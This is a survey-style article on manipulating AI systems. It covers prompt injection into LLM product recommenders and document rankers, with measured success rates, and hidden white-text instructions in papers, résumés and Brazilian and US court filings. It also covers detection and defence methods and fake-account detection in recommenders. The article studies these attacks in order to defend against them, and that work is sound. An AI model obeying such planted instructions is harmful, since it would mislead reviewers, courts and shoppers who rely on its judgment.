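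Excluding sites that accept public contributions would block this route. When Zhang and colleagues excluded eight such sites from Co-STORM's searches, an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still consider the loss important because the score may not reflect the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible for questions such as how to cancel a difficult subscription, but their measurements do not show a large loss of quality.

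### Why other tests find much weaker effects

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Amazon product data to test seven published attacks. Their system retrieved ten products, used a reranker to choose five, and asked a language model to recommend three. The target product started in tenth place. In one version, the researchers guaranteed that it stayed among the ten. In the other, more realistic version, they ran the search again on the altered description, so the product could drop out. The table averages the results for two search methods, one that matches words and one that compares vectors.

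| Attack | Altered text still retrieved | Success with retrieval guaranteed | Success with realistic retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction added to the text | 59.3% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| Injection refined by a language model | 88.3% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Review-style text from a language model | 92.3% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| Reasoning-style text from a language model | 94.8% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
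| Three gradient methods, including Kumar and Lakkaraju's | 71.3–76.8% | 1.3–2.3% | 0.8–2.0% |

The fixed instruction was unrelated to the customer's query, so adding it made the description a poorer match for the search. The reasoning-style text repeated the query several times, which improved the match and helped the product appear in the results.

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated the threat. That is fair for fixed instructions, but less so for the three attacks written by language models. Those attacks' average success rate fell only from about 54% to 47%. Even when retrieval was guaranteed, the reranker put products promoted with gradient methods among the five finalists in no more than 8% of cases, so retrieval does not explain why those methods failed.

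The tests were limited to a single small model, Qwen3-8B, which did both the reranking and the recommending. The researchers chose it partly because earlier work had found it highly vulnerable. The system also had no customer ratings or sales figures, which a real shop could use to resist a misleading description.

An attacker can also write text to pass the search step. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes a method that adds a short fragment to a planted text so that it matches a chosen query. On seven document collections, five to ten tokens were enough to put the text in the top five results almost every time. On two harder collections, about 15 tokens typically did so more than 80% of the time. The difficulty depended on how many other documents were relevant to the query, and Germain's hot-dog page had almost no such competition.

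*C-SEO Bench* reports a more sceptical result for a milder kind of change: most of the rewriting methods it tested had little effect, contrary to earlier reports. Moving a page higher in the material given to the model worked much better. In the SearchGEO tests, however, moving the planted pages up or down the search results made no significant difference, possibly because those pages contained false evidence that the other results lacked. A page that only restyles familiar information gives the model less reason to choose it, so its position may matter more.

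The studies also gave their attackers very different starting points and counted different things as success.

| Study | How the planted text reached the model | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju | The researchers always supplied it | A higher rank, in the shuffled tests |
| Nestaas and colleagues | Most requests named the researchers' website | A recommendation or citation |
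| Chen and colleagues | The researchers inserted it into the search results | A recommendation |
| Caville and colleagues | The researchers kept the edited page among the sources | First place within 20 attempts |
| Zhang and colleagues | A real search had to return the page before they added the text | A mention in the report |
| Yin and colleagues | The altered text had to pass the search and the reranker | One of three recommendations |

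The last two rows both include a search, but Zhang and colleagues added their text after it, so the text could not make the page harder to find. This order probably matters little for a short comment at the end of a long thread. In the Amazon tests, the search ran on the altered description, so an irrelevant instruction could remove the product from the results before the language model read it.

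## Can the same methods sway systems that screen people and documents?

Universities, employers, conferences and courts also use software to score or summarise the submissions they receive. A person who applies for a job or submits a paper usually writes the whole document that the software reads. They may also gain far more from one favourable decision than a seller gains from moving up one place in a ranking.

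### The pass mark problem

Researchers studied this problem before language models became common, under the name strategic classification. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) credits the model to papers by Brückner and Scheffer in 2011 and Hardt and colleagues in 2016. A decision-maker sets a rule. Each applicant has a real record, x, and can present a different one, x′, at some cost. The applicant chooses the x′ that maximises:

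value of the decision at x′ − cost of changing x to x′

The applicant's true qualifications, such as the ability to repay a loan, stay the same. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) describes the process as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and tries to account for how applicants will respond.

Suppose a college wants students whose real test score is at least 60. Each applicant values admission at 10 units and loses 1 unit for every point they fake, so anyone less than 10 points below the pass mark gains by faking.

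| Applicant | Real score | Willing to fake? | Pass mark of 60 | Pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 72 | No | Admitted | Admitted |
| Bo | 64 | No | Admitted | Rejected |
| Cal | 64 | Yes | Admitted | Admitted after faking 6 points |
| Dee | 54 | Yes | Admitted after faking 6 points | Rejected |

Raising the mark to 70 keeps Dee out, because faking 16 points would cost more than admission is worth. It also rejects Bo, who is as qualified as Cal but honest. The standard model leaves out applicants like Bo because it assumes that everyone fakes when they would gain from it. It also treats Cal's faking as harmless because admitting him is the correct decision, even though he had to spend 6 units to get a place he already deserved. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that manipulation harms the decision-maker only when the applicant is unqualified.

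Keeping the rule secret doesn't stop applicants from trying to improve their chances, for example by retaking a test or choosing easier classes, according to *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025). *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) separates changes that make someone better qualified from changes that only make them look better. Studying harder before retaking a test is a legitimate improvement, while choosing easier classes to lift an average is gaming.

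The pass mark works in the example because a weak applicant has to fake more than a strong one. Hidden instructions to a language model remove that difference, since adding a line of white text takes a minute however weak the application is. The main remaining deterrent is punishment. If an applicant has a 20% chance of being caught and the penalty is 60 units, the expected penalty is 12 units, which is more than admission is worth.

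### Messages to the reviewer's software

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to language models in manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv, using white text or tiny type. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such manuscripts. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with major strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

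The true number may be higher, because Lin searched for known phrases and authors could have removed the text before making their papers public. Similar searches of four other preprint sites found nothing.

Some people defended the instructions as traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin replies that a trap could use a neutral instruction, whereas these consistently favoured the author. The objection is strong, although the near-identical wording suggests that some authors copied the idea from others.

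Nobody appears to have shown that the hidden text got any of these papers accepted. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a handful of cases among its accepted papers for 2025, after it had made its decisions. ICML had barred reviewers from writing reviews with language models, so the text could have worked only if a reviewer broke that rule. Its *Publication Ethics* guidelines call such text scientific misconduct and compare it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. ICML kept the papers because the conference was about a week away, but reported the authors to its oversight committee.

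The following year, ICML's organisers hid their own instructions in the PDFs of papers, telling any language model to include two specific phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). In tests shortly before the submission deadline, the success rate was above 80% for most models.

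The phrases exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked every flagged review. ICML then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the person reviewing on behalf of each paper's authors had broken the rule.

This is good evidence that hidden text can influence the reviews people submit, but weaker evidence that it can get a paper accepted. Models may be less likely to follow a request to conceal a paper's faults than a request to include an odd phrase, because concealing faults conflicts with the job of reviewing.

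Planting text also creates a new risk for honest authors. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, used the same method in 2026. The computer scientist Sören Auer told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*) that he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had added the hidden text. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper.

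### Job applications and court filings

Lin also reports that job applicants have hidden white text in résumés to influence screening software, but gives no figures and no case in which this secured an interview. Such a case would be hard to establish because an applicant who gets an interview seldom knows whether the employer's software read the hidden text, or whether the résumé would have succeeded without it. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), a law firm's warning to employers, gives an example from a Brazilian court with much clearer evidence.

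According to the Brazilian legal publication Migalhas, a labour court in Parauapebas ruled on 13 May 2026 on a petition containing white text on a white background. The hidden text was an instruction to the court's AI system not to challenge the petition. Lee and Wood (2026) report in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* that the court's system, Galileu, flagged and blocked the text before its language model processed it. The court fined the two lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about US$16,000. Their side still won part of the case, but according to a document from OAB-MT, a state section of Brazil's bar association, this was because the defendant did not contest the claim. The hidden text is not known to have helped.

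A US case followed on 24 July. A plaintiff representing himself in Connecticut asked the court for a default judgment against a medical company. The filing contained instructions, in tiny white text, for any AI model reading it to agree with him. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines* describes this as apparently the first confirmed attack of its kind on an American court.

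404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes a plaintiff who hid instructions for AI in a motion to a Connecticut court. The text could not have changed the court's decision, because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings. The court noticed unusual white space on the page. The plaintiff said he was auditing the court's systems, then hid more messages in later filings and described those messages as jokes. The judge, Walter Spader, let the case continue but required him to file on paper. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, ChatGPT ruled against it. When asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT responded that it had noticed and ignored them. This was a single test, and it did not include a copy of the motion with the hidden text removed for comparison.

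The court's protection may also be narrower than it appears. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes Spader explaining that he used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian ruling and another AI tool to check his legal sources. A judge who gave a party's filing to a similar tool would expose the tool to any text hidden in the filing.

### How easily do language models change their verdicts?

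*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden instruction taken from a real manuscript. The model still listed weaknesses, despite the instruction not to. Its review was positive, but it also rated the paper very highly without the hidden text. In Lin's test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

Lin cites an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which inserted text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content also raised AI review scores, by an average of 0.45 points. A clearer explanation may deserve a slightly better score, so this result doesn't by itself show that the reviewer was fooled.

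Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, asked language models which document best answered a query. They first ran each comparison with clean documents, then added an instruction to a document the model had not chosen. One type of instruction told the model to select that document, and the other changed the definition of relevance to favour it. The table shows how often the altered document won when the instruction was at the end of the text.

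| Model | Two documents, direct order | Two documents, new definition | Four documents, direct order | Four documents, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

Larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better. Flan-T5 was the exception. In its older design, one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. Yin and colleagues suggest this makes it less sensitive to an instruction at the end. But the Flan-T5 models could not produce a valid ranking of several documents, which limits their use as a replacement.

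Yin and colleagues also measured the damage to a complete search. A simple word-matching search supplied 100 documents, the researchers added instructions to every irrelevant one, and a language model reordered them all. They scored the top ten results from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting relevant documents near the top. Across 15 models, the average score fell from 0.658 to 0.295. Under attack, most of the models produced worse results than the word-matching search alone, which scored 0.506.

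Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would rarely control every irrelevant document. In hiring, that would be like every unqualified applicant cheating at once. The four-document test is closer to a single dishonest applicant, but a real shortlist may be drawn from hundreds of applications. Attacks also tended to work less well in longer documents, where the instruction made up a smaller share of the text. Most of the test passages had fewer than 300 words, far fewer than a research paper.

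### Making the software read what people see

White text works because the software reads all the text stored in the file, including words a person can't see on the page. An institution can remove this difference by turning each page into an image, using optical character recognition (OCR) to read the visible words, and giving only those words to the model. Lin recommends comparing the OCR text with the text stored in the file. Words that appear only in the file may be hidden instructions.

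Extraction protects the model even if nobody notices the attempt, while comparison also gives the institution evidence for a penalty. But comparison can raise false alarms because OCR makes mistakes and files may contain legitimate invisible text, such as image descriptions for blind readers. Lin gives no error rates for the method. Faint text that OCR can read but people overlook could defeat both approaches. The Connecticut plaintiff similarly noted, when discussing his own penalty, that pale grey text could survive printing and scanning.

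Lee and Wood argue for checking documents before the model reads them, as Galileu did, because people can't tell from a plausible answer whose instructions produced it. They describe a test on Vincent, a legal research assistant, in which text disguised as a witness quotation made a fake login screen appear in the chat window. Vincent's maker fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Some courts add warnings to the model's instructions. Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026) sets out the protocol adopted by this Brazilian state court, with 11 guidelines that staff enter at the start of each AI session. The guidelines instruct the model to treat case documents as data, look for hidden commands and warn the user. If the signs are serious, the model must withhold its draft until the user confirms. Such warnings are easy to introduce, but they rely on the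 same model that the hidden text is meant to influence.

Structured forms limit what an attacker can submit. A field that accepts only a date or a grade cannot hold an instruction, and an employer can check a licence number with the body that issued it. Free-text boxes and attachments can still contain instructions. An applicant can also enter a false grade in a form, and extracting only the visible text from a document leaves any false claims in that text. Caville and colleagues found that, on web pages, such claims generally worked better than instructions.

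Human review can catch some of these lies, but people who review only borderline cases won't see those that manipulation has pushed above the borderline range. Suppose a conference automatically rejects papers that score below 5, accepts those above 7 and sends the rest to a person. A paper scoring 5.34 would go to a person, but if hidden text raised its score to 7.99, as in the experiment Lin cites, nobody would read it before acceptance. The conference would also need to check a random sample of the papers it accepts automatically, or have a person read every paper before accepting it.

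## Can platforms keep fake accounts and ratings out?

A large online shop receives far too many ratings and clicks for its staff to read, so software has to decide which of them should influence recommendations. This step is called input validation. The simplest checks confirm that a rating is between one and five stars, comes from a registered account and is that account's only rating of the item. Fake accounts pass these checks easily because their ratings are correct in form, even though they don't reflect anyone's real preferences.

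Platforms therefore also look for suspicious patterns and try to make fake accounts expensive to run. They can delete a suspicious rating, hold it for review, or leave it on the page but exclude it from the recommender's training data. Exclusion does the least harm to an honest customer flagged by mistake, because the rating still appears. However, a fake rating left on the page can still mislead shoppers.

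### Accounts with unusual ratings

Early detectors calculated statistics for each account and looked for extreme values. Nguyen and colleagues trace the approach to a 2005 study that used two of them. The first, rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA), measures how far a user's ratings are from everyone else's and gives more weight to items that few people have rated:

RDMA = average, over the user's items, of (difference from the item's average rating ÷ number of ratings the item has)

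Suppose a kettle has five real ratings averaging three stars. A seller's fake accounts each give it five stars and give two filler items exactly their average ratings.

- An honest customer differs by 0.5, 1 and 0.5 stars from the averages of items with 200, 400 and 100 ratings. The RDMA is (0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.005) ÷ 3 = 0.003.
- A single fake account brings the kettle to six ratings averaging 3.33. Its RDMA is (1.67 ÷ 6) ÷ 3 = 0.093, about 28 times the honest customer's.
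- Twenty fake accounts bring the kettle to 25 ratings averaging 4.6. Each has an RDMA of (0.4 ÷ 25) ÷ 3 = 0.005, close to the honest customer's.

A large attack can therefore look almost normal on this measure, because the fake ratings change the average that the detector compares them with. The 2005 study's other statistic, the average similarity between an account and its closest neighbours, helps because twenty accounts built the same way will usually resemble one another more than real customers do.

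Later detectors added statistics such as the number of items an account has rated and the gap between its ratings of a suspected target and its other ratings. A classifier then learns from labelled examples how to combine them. Nguyen and colleagues report that combining statistics improves detection, but that general-purpose statistics such as RDMA are poor at separating fake accounts from real people with unusual habits. In the kettle example, a real customer who loved the kettle and gave the two other items average marks would also score 0.093.

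Detectors can also look for sudden bursts of ratings. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) points out that these methods assume fake ratings arrive within a short time, and that their results depend on the length of the interval examined. A seller may therefore evade them by spreading fake ratings over months. *Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals* (2019) reports a satisfactory detection rate for one such method but concludes that its false alarm rate still needs to improve. False alarms may occur when honest ratings arrive in a burst, for example after a kettle is praised on television.

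### Accounts that resemble one another too closely

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a large table as a few patterns that account for most of the variation in it. In a table of ratings, it can reveal accounts whose ratings rise and fall together, and it needs no labelled examples. *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) describes a detector based on this idea:

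1. Measure the correlation between each account's ratings and every other account's. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly.
2. Count how many other accounts exceed a high correlation threshold.
3. Flag the account if that count exceeds a second threshold.

For example, with a correlation threshold of 0.9 and an account threshold of five, the detector would catch ten near-identical fakes, because each has nine close matches. It would miss a group of six, because each has only five, which doesn't exceed the threshold. Lowering either threshold would catch smaller or more varied groups, but according to the 2024 paper, a low correlation threshold may flag genuine accounts. Tests of the IndirectAD attack used only five or ten accounts, so small groups are a realistic problem.

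The 2024 paper argues that attackers could avoid detection by varying their filler ratings, but that doing so would take more effort. This argument was more convincing when people designed fake profiles by hand. RAGAN's neural network generates them automatically, so adding variety probably takes little extra effort.

*Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* cites effective attacks that do not rely on unusually high correlations, and says PCA-type methods cannot detect them accurately. It also argues that detectors focused on users recognise only the kinds of attack they were designed for. As its title suggests, it looks at items instead. If planted ratings suddenly moved film B's vector towards Ana's tastes, the shift could be a warning even if each fake account looked normal. A film can also attract a new audience without an attack, so the shift alone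 would not prove one.

### Dense groups of accounts and products

Graph methods represent customers and products as points, and each click, purchase or rating as a line joining a customer to a product. They then look for groups with unusually many lines. A common tool is the (α, β)-core, the largest part of the graph in which every customer is joined to at least α products in that part and every product to at least β customers in it.

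Suppose three fake accounts have each clicked on a popular toaster and an obscure kettle. Among the honest customers, Dan has clicked on the toaster and a lamp, Eve on the toaster only, and Finn on the lamp only. To find the (2, 3)-core, the software repeatedly removes whatever falls short:

1. Eve and Finn go, because each has clicked on only one product.
2. The lamp goes, because Dan is its only remaining customer.
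3. Dan goes, because the toaster is now his only remaining product.
4. The three fake accounts, the toaster and the kettle remain.

Clicking on unrelated products does not remove a fake account from the core, because its lines to the toaster and kettle remain. But the method cannot distinguish a paid group from students buying the same two textbooks.

The toaster and kettle example is a small version of an attack that Li, Li and colleagues (2021) call "Ride Item's Coattails" in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*. The attack relies on the same kind of false link as the fake co-visits that put a product on another product's page. Li and colleagues tested a detector for this attack, RICD, on real e-commerce data. It looks for groups of accounts and products in which nearly every account has clicked on nearly every product.

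*Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares RICD with other detectors, including the paper's own, GFDN. GFDN first records which of several cores each customer and product belongs to. It adds other information about them, sorts the customers into communities, and uses a neural network to combine information from connected customers and products. Finally, it estimates the probability that each click is fake.

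The tests used a public dataset from a fraud-detection competition and clicks from Taobao, an Alibaba shopping site. Yu and colleagues report recall, accuracy and precision (the share of flagged clicks that are fake). The false positive rates in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Detector | Taobao: recall | Taobao: false positive rate | Competition: recall | Competition: false positive rate |
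|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFDN | 98.1% | 1.4% | 87.5% | 7.0% |
| (α, β)-core | 77.7% | 2.6% | 84.2% | 10.3% |
| RICD | 100.0% | 18.8% | 61.7% | 12.2% |
| FRAUDAR, based on density | 99.3% | about 100% | 99.6% | about 100% |

FRAUDAR's recall is excellent only because it flagged practically everything. RICD's perfect recall on Taobao is also misleading, because it performed best when set to flag every click by any customer who had clicked on at least two products. At that setting, it no longer looks for groups.

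The results look better than they would on ordinary traffic because of how the clicks were labelled. Only about 4% of the Taobao clicks had labels, and Yu and colleagues treated clicks as genuine when the customer or product had only one click. These detectors can easily recognise such clicks as genuine. An honest shopper who browses several popular products is harder to distinguish from a fraudster, so the false positive rate among active customers may be much higher.

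The labels for fake clicks came from three sources. Alibaba's experts identified some by hand. They labelled others after software had narrowed the search to dense groups, even when they were not completely sure that the customer was attacking. The remaining labels came from buyers and sellers whom the researchers hired to carry out attacks. These clicks are much closer to real fraud than fake profiles generated by software, but those outside dense groups were less likely to get a label, which favours detectors that also search for dense groups.

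GFDN was also trained on 90% of the labelled clicks and tested on the other 10%. Clicks from the same group of fraudsters could appear in both parts, so the test does not show how well GFDN would recognise a new group using different methods.

Fake clicks were also unusually common in the test, making up about 15% of the labelled Taobao clicks. If only 100 of every 10,000 clicks were fake, GFDN would catch 98 of them and wrongly flag about 139 genuine ones at the same error rates, so nearly three-fifths of the flagged clicks would be genuine. Ignoring a few genuine clicks does little harm to a recommender, but closing the accounts behind them would be much harder to justify.

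In a separate test, Yu and colleagues added fake accounts to rating data from two Bitcoin trading sites. Each account gave ten fake ratings, with the highest score for the targets. GFDN caught all the fake accounts in both test sets and wrongly flagged about 7% of honest accounts in one and 5% in the other. The simple core method also caught them all but wrongly flagged about 16% of honest accounts. On real Taobao fraud, the same kind of method missed more than a fifth of the fake clicks.

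### Claims from live platforms

Evidence that Alibaba has used fraud detectors on live traffic comes from brief claims by their developers. *Online E-Commerce Fraud* reports that a detector called ATF was deployed on Taobao and had an accuracy of 98.16% there. High accuracy is weak evidence when fraud is rare, because if 1.84% of cases were fraudulent, a detector that flagged nothing would have the same accuracy. The paper also reports precision and recall of at least 97% on two large recorded datasets. These figures are more informative, but they do not show how ATF performed after fraudsters had time to adapt.

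University of Technology Sydney's *Industry Showcase* describes another detector, launched with Alibaba for the 2017 Double 11 shopping festival, which searched for fake buyers in real time. The university says it raised recall, the share of fake buyers caught, by 40%. If recall had been 50%, that could mean a relative increase to 70% or a rise of 40 percentage points to 90%. The university does not give the starting point or the number of honest buyers flagged. These claims suggest that graph methods are fast enough for a very large shop, but they are weak evidence of how much fraud remains.

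Amazon says it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. Like YouTube's totals, this self-reported figure does not show how much got past the company's checks. A higher total the following year could mean better detection, more fraud or more false alarms.

### The shortage of real, unlabelled tests

A platform normally doesn't know which of its accounts are fake, so researchers test detectors by adding fake accounts to an existing dataset and counting how many the detector finds. They treat every original account as honest, although public review data may already contain fraud. If the detector flags a real fraudster among the original accounts, they count it as a false alarm.

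In their survey *Attacks and detections in recommender systems*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that existing defences rarely focus on real, unlabelled data. High recall on injected attacks may therefore show only that a detector catches the kinds of attack its designers had in mind. *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning* adds that existing methods work against traditional attacks, but that newer, better concealed ones are increasingly difficult to detect.

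A platform could estimate how many of its flags are correct by investigating a random sample of flagged accounts, using payment records or other evidence that the detector did not see. To estimate what share of all fake accounts the detector catches, the platform would also need to investigate a random sample of cleared accounts, and this sample would have to be large if fraud is rare. If one cleared account in 1,000 were fake, a sample of 500 would probably contain none.

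### Making fake accounts more expensive

A platform can deter an attack without identifying every fake account if running the accounts costs more than the attack earns. Suppose a kettle seller needs 40 fake accounts at $5 each and makes $8 on every kettle. The seller breaks even after 25 extra sales. If new checks raise the cost to $50 per account, breaking even takes 250 extra sales.

Platforms can make fake ratings more expensive by counting only ratings from verified purchases. A seller can still pay people to buy a product and reimburse them, but loses the platform's commission each time. On a $30 kettle with a 15% commission, that is $4.50 per rating, plus postage and the cost of the kettle. The protection is weaker for cheap or digital products, and many video and social media sites have no purchases to verify. The rule also discards useful information from honest users, who view far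 more products than they buy.

Account checks, such as requiring a phone number or identity document, make it harder for one person to register hundreds of accounts. These checks also deter honest users who value their privacy, and they don't stop real customers from being paid for dishonest ratings. Resnick and Sami cite a side market where people could buy votes on Digg, a site that recommended articles.

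Rate limits restrict how much one account or device can do in a given time. Without them, the seller who needed 26 fake shared visits to get a kettle onto the toaster's page could make them in minutes. If the site counted only one such visit per device each day, the seller would need 26 days with one device, or 26 devices to finish in a day. The delay gives other detectors more time, but a very strict limit would also ignore repeat visits from honest shoppers comparing products.

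### Influence that accounts have to earn

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, propose letting anyone create accounts but giving new ones almost no influence. An account gains influence over a customer's recommendations only when its ratings help predict what that customer likes. Their method, the influence limiter, works separately for each customer, or for a group that receives identical recommendations:

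1. When an account rates an item, the software calculates how far this would move the item's predicted rating for Ben.
2. It allows only part of that movement, depending on the account's record.
3. If Ben later rates the item, the software checks whether the movement made the prediction more accurate or less.
4. It adds the improvement to the account's record, or subtracts the damage.

The limit on the next item is:

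greatest damage allowed = improvement so far, minus damage so far, + c ÷ n

Here, n is the number of fake accounts the platform wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it will tolerate. No account can do more than c ÷ n of net damage, so n accounts together can do no more than c. This limit holds however few honest raters there are, under what Resnick and Sami call mild technical assumptions about the attack. Rating honestly is also the best way to maximise one's influence.

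A simplified example shows how this disadvantages honest people. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, errors are squared, and the platform sets c = 1 and n = 100. A new account starts with a weight of 0.01. The platform predicts a rating of 0.5 for Ben, who later gives a 1. At full weight, the account's rating would have moved the prediction to 0.7 and reduced the error from 0.25 to 0.09, an improvement of 0.16. At a weight of 0.01, the account earns a credit of 0.0016, which raises its weight to 0.0116.

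If every rating is equally helpful, an account's weight grows by 16% with each one and reaches 1 after 32 ratings. To withstand 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the platform would have to start each account at a weight of 0.0001, and an honest account would need 63 ratings to reach 1, about twice as many.

Resnick and Sami prove that the information discarded from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n ÷ c, and that any method with the same guarantee must discard an amount that grows at this rate in the worst case. A knowledgeable newcomer looks much like a lucky guesser until there are many ratings to compare, so a system that limits lucky guessers must also limit knowledgeable newcomers. To withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, the system would have to ignore all honest ratings.

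The wait may be impractical in an ordinary shop. In the example, Ben would have to rate 32 items that an account had rated first before the account earned full influence over his recommendations, and many customers never rate that many products. Applying the limiter to groups would shorten the wait, but Resnick and Sami leave how to combine information from several customers safely to future work.

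The guarantee also concerns total prediction error, which a dishonest seller may not care about. An account could gain influence with dozens of useful ratings and then use it to promote one bad kettle. The total damage to Ben's recommendations would stay within the permitted limit, but the seller would still get the sale. Resnick and Sami explicitly aim to limit net damage, not damage on any single item.

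Resnick and Sami's measure of damage counts only the immediate change in a prediction. A fake rating could do little harm at first but distort how the recommender interprets later ratings. They consider this a serious threat because an attacker who knows the algorithm can calculate such effects in advance. Their letter contains proofs but no trial on a live platform.

### Legal penalties

Like account checks, legal penalties raise the expected cost of an attack. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule in force since October 2024 prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including ratings without text. It also prohibits trade in fake followers, views and likes for commercial purposes. Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

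Fake clicks that link a kettle to a toaster appear to fall outside both prohibitions, because they are neither reviews nor a public measure of social media influence. General laws against deceptive business practices may still apply. The rule mainly targets the businesses behind fake reviews and does not make a platform liable merely for hosting them.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess serious risks from their services at least once a year, including risks to elections, public health and consumer protection. They must consider how their recommender systems and deliberate manipulation, such as the use of fake accounts, affect these risks, and then take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

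In December 2024, after Romania's presidential election, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act over its handling of election risks. The investigation covers TikTok's recommender system and coordinated manipulation by inauthentic accounts. Opening proceedings does not establish a breach. A year later, the Commission fined X €120 million under the same law, partly because users could pay for a "verified" badge without X meaningfully checking who they were. That decision concerned misleading design and transparency, not X's duty to assess manipulation.

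## Does training a model to withstand attack work?

Some fake accounts will get past any detector, so researchers also try to build recommenders that are less affected by false data. In adversarial training, a model learns from worst-case disturbances so that they change its output less, and researchers then attack the model to test how well it resists. Certified robustness goes further by proving that no attack below a stated size can change the output by more than a stated amount.

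### Learning from the worst disturbance

Much of this work builds on Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), which He, He and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (2018). *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020) credits them with the first adversarial learning framework for recommendation.

APR starts from an ordinary way of training a recommender to rank. The training software takes a user, an item the user chose and an item they did not, and calculates a loss that is small when the chosen item scores well above the other:

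ranking loss = −ln σ(score of chosen item − score of other item)

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. APR adds the same loss a second time, calculated after a disturbance:

APR loss = L(Θ) + λ × L(Θ + Δ)

Here, Θ is the model's parameters (the users' and items' vectors), Δ is the disturbance no larger than ε that raises the loss the most, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Training alternates between finding the most harmful disturbance and adjusting the parameters to reduce both losses.

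Finding the exact worst disturbance would take too long, so APR takes a single step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

Δ = ε × Γ ÷ ‖Γ‖

Γ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the disturbance. Dividing it by its length, ‖Γ‖, keeps only its direction, so the step always has length ε.

Suppose Ana, whose vector is (1.0, −0.5), has watched film A but not film B. The table shows a step of length 0.2 applied to each of the three vectors.

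| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1.00, −0.50) | (1.01, −0.30) |
| Film A | (0.80, −0.60) | (0.62, −0.51) |
| Film B | (0.90, 0.80) | (1.08, 0.71) |
| Score of film A | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Score of film B | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Ranking loss | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The small shifts are enough to put film B ahead. With λ set to 1, the APR loss is 0.44 + 0.74 = 1.18. Further training reduces this loss by moving the original vectors until film A's lead is large enough that it stays ahead after shifts of this size.

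### A disturbed parameter is not a fake rating

An attacker with fake accounts can change Ana's vector only indirectly, through retraining. APR also had a different stated purpose, which was to improve predictions. Its developers took a model's sensitivity to small parameter changes as a sign that it might predict poorly on new data.

*Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) reports that APR's training reduced the effect of single-step disturbances on accuracy by up to 88%. But the model had trained on the same kind of disturbance, and the test did not involve fake accounts.

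A model whose rankings change little when its vectors shift slightly might still resist the shifts that fake ratings cause. However, a few fake ratings can move an obscure item's vector much further than ε. APR also minimises its loss over every account in the training data, including the fake ones, so it may make their apparent liking for the target more robust too. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether APR helps against fake accounts.

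### Adjusting the disturbance to the user

One research group reported such experiments in two 2024 papers, each proposing a version of APR that disturbs some users' vectors more than others'.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, first examined which users an attack affects. They trained recommenders on poisoned data for 300 rounds and checked every 30 rounds which users had a target item in their top 50. Most users never did, and almost none did at all ten checks. The affected users were more often those whose behaviour the model already predicted well. The researchers think this is because a model that closely fits a user's history also learns the false links that fake accounts create between that history and the target.

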